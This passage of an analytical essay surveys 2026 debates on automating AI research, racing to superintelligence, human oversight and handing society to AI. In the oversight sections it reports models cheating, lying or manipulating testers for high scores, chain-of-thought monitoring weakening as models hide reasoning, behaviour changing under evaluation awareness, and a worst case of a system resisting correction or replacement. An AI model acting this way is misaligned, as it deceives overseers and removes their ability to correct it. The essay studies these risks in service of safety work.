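| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The best wait before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk only a little while people keep dying, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. The best wait is also longer if people care less about the distant future, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

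One simplification in the model exaggerates how many people would die during a wait. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, and an average of 40 remaining years makes that chance one in 40. Among 8.2 billion people, this would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which is lower because the world's population is fairly young. Using the real rate in Bostrom's equation lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to more than eleven years. That is an overestimate, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right answer is probably still years rather than months.

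Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In his model, very rapid progress lasts weeks or months and is followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress, so the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He adds pass-or-fail tests and makes the launch date depend on the results, but notes that the tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on them.

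He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He notes that if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, the best launch date might be decades later, because people could wait for a safer system and still live to see it. Narrower AI tools for medicine could therefore weaken the case for a fast route to superintelligence.

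One objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that society shouldn't base its decisions only on the interests of living people. The reply was that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't justify leaving out future generations. Another reply included the concession that people's concern for their children is a reason to launch later.

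### Getting there first

Many people inside the leading laboratories give a different reason for speed. They think somebody will build superintelligence soon, and that the most careful developers need to be ahead so they can use their lead to work on safety. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this view in "Against SURA", a post from autumn 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the position that a company, employee or country worried about superintelligence should stop working on it whatever others do.

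Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out the fallback, Plan C, as four steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They devote all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
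4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

On this view, a careful laboratory that stops early loses time it could have spent on safety and leaves the most advanced AI to less careful people. Bostrom's model supports part of this argument, because it predicts that a few months with the finished system are worth more than the same number of months before it is finished. But he assumes that whoever has the system can choose how long to pause, whereas in Plan C the runner-up determines how long the pause can last.

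People disagree about how well the plan could work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gave a very well-executed version more than a 90% chance of success. Alexander started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe and roughly halved it, so the figure is a personal judgement, not based on any study of what a laboratory could do in the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks Plan C might work, but that the laboratories would very likely carry it out badly.

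Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published his reply on 28 November 2026. He says Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people decide they are the good side and must get the powerful technology first. He draws on an older essay by Alexander that recommends "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest argument that work better for people who are right than for those who are wrong. A race for superintelligence, by contrast, works equally well for both. Buterin blames a "small-coalition" way of thinking, in which a small group trusts itself to act for everyone. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

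His objection shows a practical weakness in the plan. Any laboratory can regard itself as the careful one, and if several do, each will speed up to build a lead over the others. They may all automate AI research sooner without any of them having a lead to use. But the objection doesn't settle what a careful laboratory should do if it proposes a pause and the others refuse.

Alexander pressed that point in his answer, which is quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He said his first choice had always been a mutual pause, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both attempts fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He compared this to opposing war without asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace responded with a different comparison, in which a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the Mexican government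 and a group of citizens raises its own militia to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. A government that had stopped the cartel would hardly reward the militia.

The comparison with war overlooks that, unlike a Ukrainian shell, a superintelligence its makers can't control endangers everybody, including them. Being first therefore helps only if the careful laboratory is much less likely than its rivals to lose control, and that advantage outweighs the extra danger from a faster race.

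*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a middle course, in which a laboratory stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The laboratory would lose some of its lead but could still compete. Irving acknowledges that a company might find it hard to make such a promise, since it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

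### Opening the loop to everyone

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objects to the idea that one careful laboratory should hold the lead. In a proposal that Simon Willison (2026) reposted on 10 June, Howard suggested that if a leading laboratory really wants to slow recursive self-improvement, it should agree not to use its top-ranked model for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and nobody would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of using its best model for its own research while blocking others from doing the same.

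The proposal would hold the frontier still only briefly. A rival could use the top model to build a better one and take first place. It would then have to stop using its own model for research, but the others could use that model to overtake it. A different laboratory would lead each time, and the rule would stop any one company from using a private lead to build a bigger one.

Howard himself wants to open self-improvement up and "democratize it as much as possible", not slow it down. He offered the rule as a test for companies that say they want to go slower. His view is incompatible with Plan C, which depends on the gap he wants to close between the leaders and everyone else.

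In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam makes a fuller case for broad access. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, and thinks widely available AI would help people defend their own computer systems and let different AIs check one another. He would reconsider if he came to believe that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with Alexander is largely about whether one could, since sharing a technology widely protects people well against tyranny but does little to keep them safe if any single user can destroy everyone.

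### Whether speed requires removing people

Most of these arguments support faster research under human direction. They would support fully autonomous recursive self-improvement only if human direction greatly slowed research and barely made it safer. In the delay calculation, postponing superintelligence by a month leads to about 5 million more deaths on the most generous assumptions. Human direction that causes a month's delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of universal death by 0.06 percentage points.

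The benefits Amodei describes depend on capable AI arriving and being safe, and a process that people still steered would deliver them just as surely. Bostrom's advice requires people who can read the test results and hold back a launch, so it rules out a process that nobody can stop, but it allows a great deal of automation before that point.

Alexander's position is closer to the autonomous version. Mowshowitz describes success under Plan C as keeping AI safe enough, for long enough, that it can take over the alignment research. In the final months, AI might do most of the work that decides whether its successors are safe, and people might not understand all of it. But Alexander would prefer to stop the race, and this is a fallback in case it continues.

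Howard's proposal concerns who may use the loop, and lets each user decide how closely to supervise it. With thousands of users, some would probably choose not to supervise it at all. Clune comes closest to defending self-improving AI as a goal in itself, and his company exists to build it. But his essay doesn't argue that people should stop directing the process, and his promise to "steward" it suggests he expects them to stay involved.

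## The case for keeping people in the research loop until AI can be controlled

Some people who expect AI to run its own research one day think it would be reckless to let it do so now. Nobody can yet make sure that an AI system has the aims its developers intended, or reliably find out when it doesn't. Until somebody can, those who hold this view want humans to understand the research, decide which systems to build next and be able to stop the work. Others would refuse to hand over control even to AI that behaved perfectly, but this argument doesn't settle whether they are right.

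In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist says he wants laboratories to keep people in the research process while they strengthen alignment and monitoring, and to slow down together when they need time to gain confidence in those measures (Pachocki, 2026). Internal results lead him to expect that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but he says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't endorse greatly accelerating the field as a collective choice.

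He worries most about how models behave in situations their training didn't cover. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, and when it thinks nobody is watching. Laboratories have two main ways to train models to behave well, and he thinks both can fail. They can reward good behaviour, which works in ordinary cases but may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Or they can build good behaviour into the text the model first learns from, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to compromise its principles to reach them.

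In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with goals of their own would run things as people do now, and nobody could stop them. He thinks the odds of this would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself.

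The even odds apply only to the fastest route, which he doesn't expect developers to take. He still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. He says that no forecasting model or set of past cases could produce a reliable number, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%. His reasons are more useful than the figure. Current methods produce models that seek high scores, and some of them cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An automated laboratory would depend on what such models report about their own work.

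Pachocki also co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper warns that people may have little or no oversight of automated research, so superintelligent systems could permanently escape their control. The 22 authors ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research and to develop ways to limit that automation.

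### More research than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text an automated laboratory would produce. A fast AI agent generates about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), so ten thousand agents would generate roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, could read about 100 million words a day on average, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power, which has more than tripled each year since 2022, the same researchers could read only about a millionth of the output four years later.

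This comparison overstates the problem, since nobody reads every note a human colleague makes either. Reviewers could concentrate on the results and read a random sample of the rest. But a sample is likely to miss rare problems. Reviewers who read one page in 10,000 have about a 63% chance of seeing a problem that appears on 10,000 pages and a 1% chance of seeing one that appears on 100, and they would still have to recognise it.

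The alternative is to have AI summarise the work. The summaries help only if they are honest and include what matters, so the laboratory would need a trustworthy AI to find out whether its other AIs were trustworthy.

For now, chain-of-thought monitoring makes this easier. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another program can check it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models have no direct incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any out. Lermen adds that automated researchers seeking efficiency might adopt designs in which models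 reason in numbers that people can't read, instead of in words.

People also check a system less when it is usually right. Lermen cites research that found this pattern in other kinds of automation, and he expects it to be stronger in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026), Chan and his co-authors warn that people who withdraw from the research may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A laboratory that took its staff off daily research for a few years might find it hard to put them back in charge.

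### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

In an automated laboratory, the current model would help write its successor's training data, grade its answers and design its tests. Pachocki notes that AI already does most of the grading when developers train models to behave well. Suppose a model grades answers that sound right slightly higher than answers that are right. Even if no model intends harm, training on those grades can give the successor the same bias, perhaps a little stronger, and the successor then grades the next model.

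Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended aims if the one before it had them, and that lost aims never come back. If the generations are independent, the chance that the aims survive twenty of them is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 0.67. A process that looks safe at each step fails one time in three. (The 98% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.)

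Checks between generations change the result a great deal. Suppose the laboratory tests every new model and, whenever it finds that the aims have changed, discards the model and trains another from the same predecessor. Then only the failures that the test misses reach the next generation:

| Share of failures that the test catches | Chance that the aims survive 20 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
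| Half | 82% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.6% |
| 90% at first, falling steadily to none by the twentieth generation | 80% |

A test that catches nine failures in ten cuts the overall risk from 33% to 4%. To get this benefit, people need a good test at one point in each cycle and the authority to reject a model that fails it. They don't have to read everything the agents write. People may therefore be most valuable in deciding whether to accept a successor, even if AI does most of the work before that.

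The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because more capable models are often better at noticing when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, but measurements of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on thinking it was in a test.

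The table also assumes that the test works equally well for every kind of flaw. If the old model runs the test, it may share the new model's flaw and miss it, so the catch rate for that flaw could be close to zero. But if all failures have the same cause, such as a weakness in the training method, twenty generations may be hardly riskier than one, because the cause is either present from the start or absent throughout.

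People could also lose the ability to reject a model. In Lermen's worst case, a system far more capable than people misrepresents its intentions, resists correction and prevents anyone from replacing it. Developers could then no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain the new one or pause, so even a perfectly accurate test would come too late.

### Less time to respond

Lermen starts with a simple model of the speed of automated research. Let *C* be the AI's research ability and *t* be time. If the AI improves at a rate proportional to its current ability, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, where *k* is a constant, and its ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The time between doublings would shrink only if the rate of improvement grew more than proportionally with ability.

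Two exponential trends already drive AI progress. Laboratories' computing power doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together they double effective computing power every 1/(1/7 + 1/8) = 3.7 months. If automated research cut the eight months to four while the supply of chips grew as before, the combined doubling time would fall to about 2.5 months. Faster research would leave people less time to react, but the supply of chips would limit the speedup.

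Chan and his co-authors think the acceleration could be much greater, since full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. Dong's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains the calculation behind their best-known figure. The calculation depends on *r*, the return to research effort, and the gains speed up when *r* is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could be ten times faster after about 18 months.

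At that speed, a three-month safety study would span two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The laboratory might replace the model being studied several times before the staff had their results. The 18 months leading up to that speed would be difficult too. If the speed rose by a constant percentage each month until it was ten times today's, those months would contain almost six years' worth of progress at today's rate.

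The estimate of *r* comes from a period when people did the research and had more computing power each year, so it may not apply to an automated laboratory that is short of chips. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that the paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and doesn't present an intelligence explosion as inevitable. Progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or data, diminishing returns, long training runs or tasks that AI can't do, which would give people more time to react. But agents would still write more than anyone could read, and flaws could still pass from model to model over a longer period.

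### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues also asked about these risks in their 2025 interviews with 25 people. They found seven by searching for papers on self-improvement and automated research, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations, including recommendations of people likely to disagree. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included 14 core questions about how AI would automate research, what companies would do with such systems, how the risks compared with other AI risks, and whether there were any "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

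Twenty of the 25 put the automation of AI research among the most serious and pressing risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned concentration of power. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Many therefore took the danger seriously without being convinced that growth would be explosive.

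The participants agreed about the risk but were split on red lines for when laboratories should stop, and even supporters saw problems with them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to apply but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one closer to the danger, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One participant said that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, while one drawn too late would be useless. Almost all favoured more transparency, for example through compulsory reporting of how much research AI does.

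The 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, because most of the people Field and his colleagues invited did not take part, and those who thought the subject important were probably more likely to accept. One person devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted the answers to the main questions, including those about risk and red lines. Nobody measured whether a second human reader would have sorted them the same way. The interviews took place before most of the advances and incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

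### Having AI do the safety research

If AI can speed up research, it can also speed up research on keeping AI under control. The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents beat two human researchers on an open safety problem gives this reply some support, though the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Lermen expects automation to help capability research much more than alignment research. An AI that tries to write better code gets a score after each attempt. Honesty is much harder to score, because a model that succeeds in deceiving its testers looks the same to them as an honest one. Alignment research also has open conceptual questions, such as what an AI should do when two people with authority over it give it conflicting instructions. Anthropic's result is consistent with his argument, since the agents succeeded on a safety problem for which people had already defined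 a numerical score.

Researchers may be able to do the same for more of alignment than he expects. Some safety results are easy to check once an AI has found them. For example, if an AI finds a prompt that seems to make a model misbehave, people can try it. It is much harder to check that a model will never misbehave, and a laboratory would need something closer to that assurance before it let the research loop run without people.

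Despite his warnings, Pachocki is relying on automated alignment research. He doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations. He also says that advances in alignment have usually come with general progress in AI. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once laboratories had built models that reason in words. He thinks the strongest reason to continue training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

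Kahn calls this argument circular, because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, adds that building an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to building a self-improving AI, and that OpenAI isn't trying to avoid self-improvement. A laboratory that tried to build only an automated alignment researcher would probably end up with most of what it needed for a self-improvement loop that runs without people.

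The plan isn't circular if people can check each step. A laboratory could use one model to improve its monitoring, confirm that the monitoring works, and only then train a stronger model. But if it trains the stronger model first, or if its only evidence that the monitoring works comes from the AI being monitored, the plan assumes the safety it is supposed to provide. Pachocki's proposal to slow down when confidence is low is therefore essential to his case for automation. The proposal works only if OpenAI is willing to let a rival get ahead or can persuade the rival to slow down too.

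### Whether people are still in the loop

Another reply is that human review may already exist mostly in name. InfoCom reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president for AI research and a co-author of the September paper, thinks people already need AI systems to monitor AI agents because people can't do it well enough themselves. Outside investigators of a large security incident involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 needed AI to analyse what had happened.

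Kahn's figures for OpenAI also suggest that people see only part of the work. In mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Someone running $7,000 worth of agents a day probably doesn't read most of what those agents write. Several teams had also stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work.

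Yet people at OpenAI still make the most important decisions. Very little of the work they delegate to agents is high-level planning, and the company paused some training after the summer's incident. They appear to have given up much of the detailed checking but kept control of the direction and the ability to stop. It is uncertain how long they can keep that control without knowing the details, because a manager who uses an AI's summary to decide whether to stop is partly letting the AI decide.

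If human review has become a formality, the example of the twenty generations suggests that laboratories should repair it rather than drop it. A reviewer who approves every model catches no failures, but a test that catches only half of them cuts the risk from 33% to 18%. Outsiders could get some idea of whether a laboratory's review is a formality by asking how often its reviewers reject or delay a model, and whether they can explain why from evidence they understand.

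It is less clear when people could safely step back. Christiano wants developers to slow down until there is enough security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. Pachocki says that laboratories must scale up their systems only as fast as confidence in safety allows, but he doesn't describe a result that would justify letting the loop run without people. Without such a result, a cautious laboratory might keep people in the loop indefinitely, and a laboratory under pressure from its rivals could decide at any time that its AI was safe enough.

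## The case against handing society over to AI, even AI that behaves well

Some critics would not want an AI to run AI research by itself even if a laboratory could prove that the AI had exactly the aims people intended. They expect that AI that keeps designing better successors would eventually do most work better than people can, including running companies and governments. People might then transfer society's main decisions to AI, either on purpose or a little at a time. These critics think such a transfer, usually called a handover, would be bad even if the AI looked after everyone well.

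### How people could lose control without choosing to

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, made the economic argument in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, as his personal view. In it, he imagines a company that needs almost no human labour. Its AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, decide where to invest and make the products, and they do this better than AI-assisted staff at rival companies. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop taking part in decisions.

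A made-up example shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose the firms in a market make a 4% profit on sales, and having people approve decisions costs each firm 3% of sales. A firm that drops human approval can cut its prices by 3% and earn as much as before. A rival that matches the price but keeps its managers now makes about 1%. If the law required every firm to keep human approval, no firm could gain by dropping it, and customers would keep paying the extra 3%.

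Without such a law, people as a whole lose control of the economy even though each owner makes a sensible choice. Ball thinks the market could then serve machines' demands as much as people's. He leaves open what would happen next. AI that cared about people might make them rich, a few people might hold enormous power over the rest, or everyone might gradually lose influence, first over the economy and then over politics.

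Ball calls the belief that something like this will happen the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry share the belief because it seems inevitable, not because they like it. He rejects it, and thinks the people who hold it overestimate how fast the change will happen. He said that someone who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has.

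Employment is only indirect evidence about control. A firm can keep all its staff and still let AI choose its strategy. People may also keep their jobs while AI can't do a few essential tasks, then lose them quickly once it can. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and has said that if autonomous companies began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a more general version of the argument in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part. An employer who needs workers has to offer them something, and so does a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can take over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants. Citizens could still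 vote and consumers could still choose what to buy, but both would have less influence. The losses could reinforce one another, because economic power affects politics and culture. Kulveit and his colleagues think people might never regain their influence, even if no AI rebels.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the question of how anyone could measure whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, the prediction of gradual disempowerment could still be right, but it would be hard to test, since some loss of influence would have happened anyway. Researchers would need to separate the effect of AI from older trends, for example by comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't.

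### Consent

The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to handover mainly because most of humanity has never agreed to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who works at one of the large AI laboratories. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

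Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks and doesn't name him, so her account is good evidence that some people who build AI think this way, but weak evidence of how many do. She doesn't claim to know whether a handover will happen, and notes that the people closest to a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society. She argues that even a handover that goes well would leave people comfortable in a civilisation they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or how people would still be useful to one another.

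A referendum could deal with part of this objection, since people might vote for a handover. But voters can usually reverse a decision at a later election, whereas a permanent handover would also bind people not yet born. A permanent handover would need stronger consent than an ordinary law, and it is unclear who could give it.

People can also hand things over to AI without a vote. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a "tool-assisted speedrun" of the video game Pokémon Blue, in which software plays the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game before, but he got a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou had earlier written that his own artistic skills would always remain minimal, partly because of AI. Nobody lost a legal right, but if enough of life went the same way, people could remain formally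 free while very little depended on what they did.

Ball gives a different reason for keeping people in charge, which is that they built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on running it, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The Salient, a student publication, objects that this defends human control without explaining what makes human life valuable. The objection has some force, since building something doesn't always give the builder a right to run it for ever. Consent is a better foundation for Ball's view. Most people think that adults may run their own lives even if somebody else would run them better, and without first having to show what makes their lives valuable.

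### The case for a handover

Scott Alexander, who defended racing as a fallback if a pause fails, also defends some forms of handover. In *Against Against Handover*, he distinguishes "handoverism" from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace people or override their interests. He strongly opposes successionism. A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks aligned AI in positions of control might serve them well.

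Alexander sees the state as a service that provides public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that cities would use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He thinks people resist the idea because they want leaders of their own kind, a preference he compares to nationalism.

Alexander's other argument starts from almost the same premise as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Would-be tyrants fail in democracies because they need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI can replace both, a president or small group that commanded the AI could seize power and keep it permanently. Spreading AI evenly through the economy wouldn't solve this, because an army still has to take orders from someone. Kulveit and his colleagues see the loss of this check as a reason to keep people necessary, while Alexander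 sees it as a reason to give AI some authority of its own, so that no person can turn it against everyone else.

He describes five arrangements, from the weakest handover to the strongest. Michael Parekh, an investor who writes a newsletter about AI, lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name suggests an AI in the role of the Turkish army, which for decades left everyday government to politicians but intervened when it thought they were betraying Kemal Atatürk's republic. In the last, God, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo understands Alexander to favour this one, and doubts that people could ever establish that the AI was benevolent.

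The comparison with rubbish collection works better for arrangements that give AI less power. A city can see whether its streets are clean and dismiss the contractor if they aren't, and voters can remove a president. Someone who asks a godlike AI to run the world has no other provider to turn to, so the argument for automating services doesn't justify giving up the power to change the provider.

Alexander's worry about human tyrants is harder to answer, because measures against an AI takeover can give a few people more power. The Salient understood Ball to want access to advanced AI restricted to a trusted few, perhaps through nationalisation, and called the result a government-run monopoly. (The Crimson instead reported his remark about giving up liberal principles as a warning about what might happen if autonomous companies won.) Opponents of handover therefore also need a way to stop whoever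 controls the AI from using it against them.

### Whether an aligned AI would give control back

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a limit on superintelligence because of the worry that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if people can't understand it. This can sound like a contradiction, because an aligned AI does what people want, so it would give control back if they wanted it.

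Whether that reply works depends on what the AI is aligned with. An AI that cares about human welfare might refuse to give back control of hospitals if it expected thousands of patients to die as a result. An AI that follows instructions would give it back, but it would need a rule for whose instructions to follow if a president, a court and the company that built it disagreed. A laboratory that wants people to be able to take back control would therefore have to train its AI to hand it over even when the AI thinks this is a mistake, and somebody would have to decide who is entitled to ask for it.

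Even if the AI would obey, people might not know when to give an order. They would have to notice that something was wrong, and if the AI's decisions were too complicated to follow, they would depend on its explanations to tell. An honest AI could still influence them by choosing which few considerations to mention out of thousands.

But people often control experts they don't understand. Patients can't follow everything a surgeon does, yet they can compare survival rates, ask another surgeon or refuse the operation. Such methods work well when results are visible fairly soon and the same kind of decision comes up many times, but badly when a decision happens once or takes decades to show its effects, as with a new constitution. OpenAI is therefore right to say only that such an AI "may" be beyond control.

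People might also ask for control back and be unable to take over. Suppose AI has run a country's electricity grid for thirty years, and no living engineer has ever run it without AI. Even if the AI agreed to return control at once, nobody would be able to run the grid. The country could avoid this by training engineers and regularly letting them run parts of the grid, but it would have to pay to maintain skills it rarely used.

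Ball's scenario raises a further problem because it involves many AIs. Each company's AI might obey its owner perfectly and give back control as soon as the owner asked, but any owner who took it back would lose business to those who didn't. People could therefore lose control of the whole economy even if every AI in it were aligned, because no single AI would control the economy, so none could hand it back.

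This supports OpenAI's worry but weakens the case for its remedy. A limit on how intelligent AI can become would help people understand its decisions and perhaps keep the skills to take over. It would do much less to reduce competitive pressure, because a company may replace its managers with AI that is only slightly better, or no better but much faster and cheaper. Requiring every competing firm to leave certain decisions to people would address that pressure more directly.

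### When managers approve everything

It can be hard to tell where automating tasks ends and a handover begins. Imagine a furniture company whose AI recommends prices, suppliers and new designs. Three managers each spend 20 hours a week reviewing its recommendations. At first the AI makes 500 a week, so the managers can spend about seven minutes on each recommendation, and they reject one in ten. Several years later it makes 50,000 a week, and the managers spend about four seconds on each and approve them all.

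The managers may approve the AI's plans because it has learned what they want, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that they have lost control. A better test is whether they can still change the company's aims. Suppose they decide to keep a factory open because a town depends on it, although closing it would be cheaper. If the AI then makes the best plan it can with the factory open, the managers still run the company, even if they approve every detail of the plan.

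Now suppose the managers can't estimate the cost of keeping the factory open without asking the AI, rivals have cut prices so far that the company can match them only by closing the factory, and the bank's AI withdraws credit from firms that ignore their own AI's advice. The managers can still legally say no, but they can't judge when they should, and the company wouldn't survive if they did. In practice they have handed control to the AI, even though no single day marks the change and their job descriptions may be the same as before.

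The company could guard against part of this by having its managers make 50 randomly chosen decisions each week before seeing the AI's recommendations. They would have more than an hour for each, keep their skills, and find out where they and the AI disagree. The pressure from rivals and the bank would remain, and only common rules could ease it.

An AI laboratory is in the same position as the furniture company, except that the AI's recommendations include the design of the next AI. If the laboratory's managers approve successors they don't understand, each mistake can affect the advice they get about the next successor. Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement might therefore turn task automation into a handover sooner than automation would in any other industry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has called on governments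 to require reports on how much of this loop companies have automated.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began quarrelling publicly over these arguments in November. Sam Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Greg Brockman both thought giving AI control was a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

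Around the same time, an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, though nobody had yet verified the proof. On Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a future where everyone had more agency was possible, but that the whole industry would probably have to change course to reach it. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who complained that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

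On 25 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions, and that leading AI executives were resisting the idea. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces the report's opening, where these claims appear. Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a court case, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

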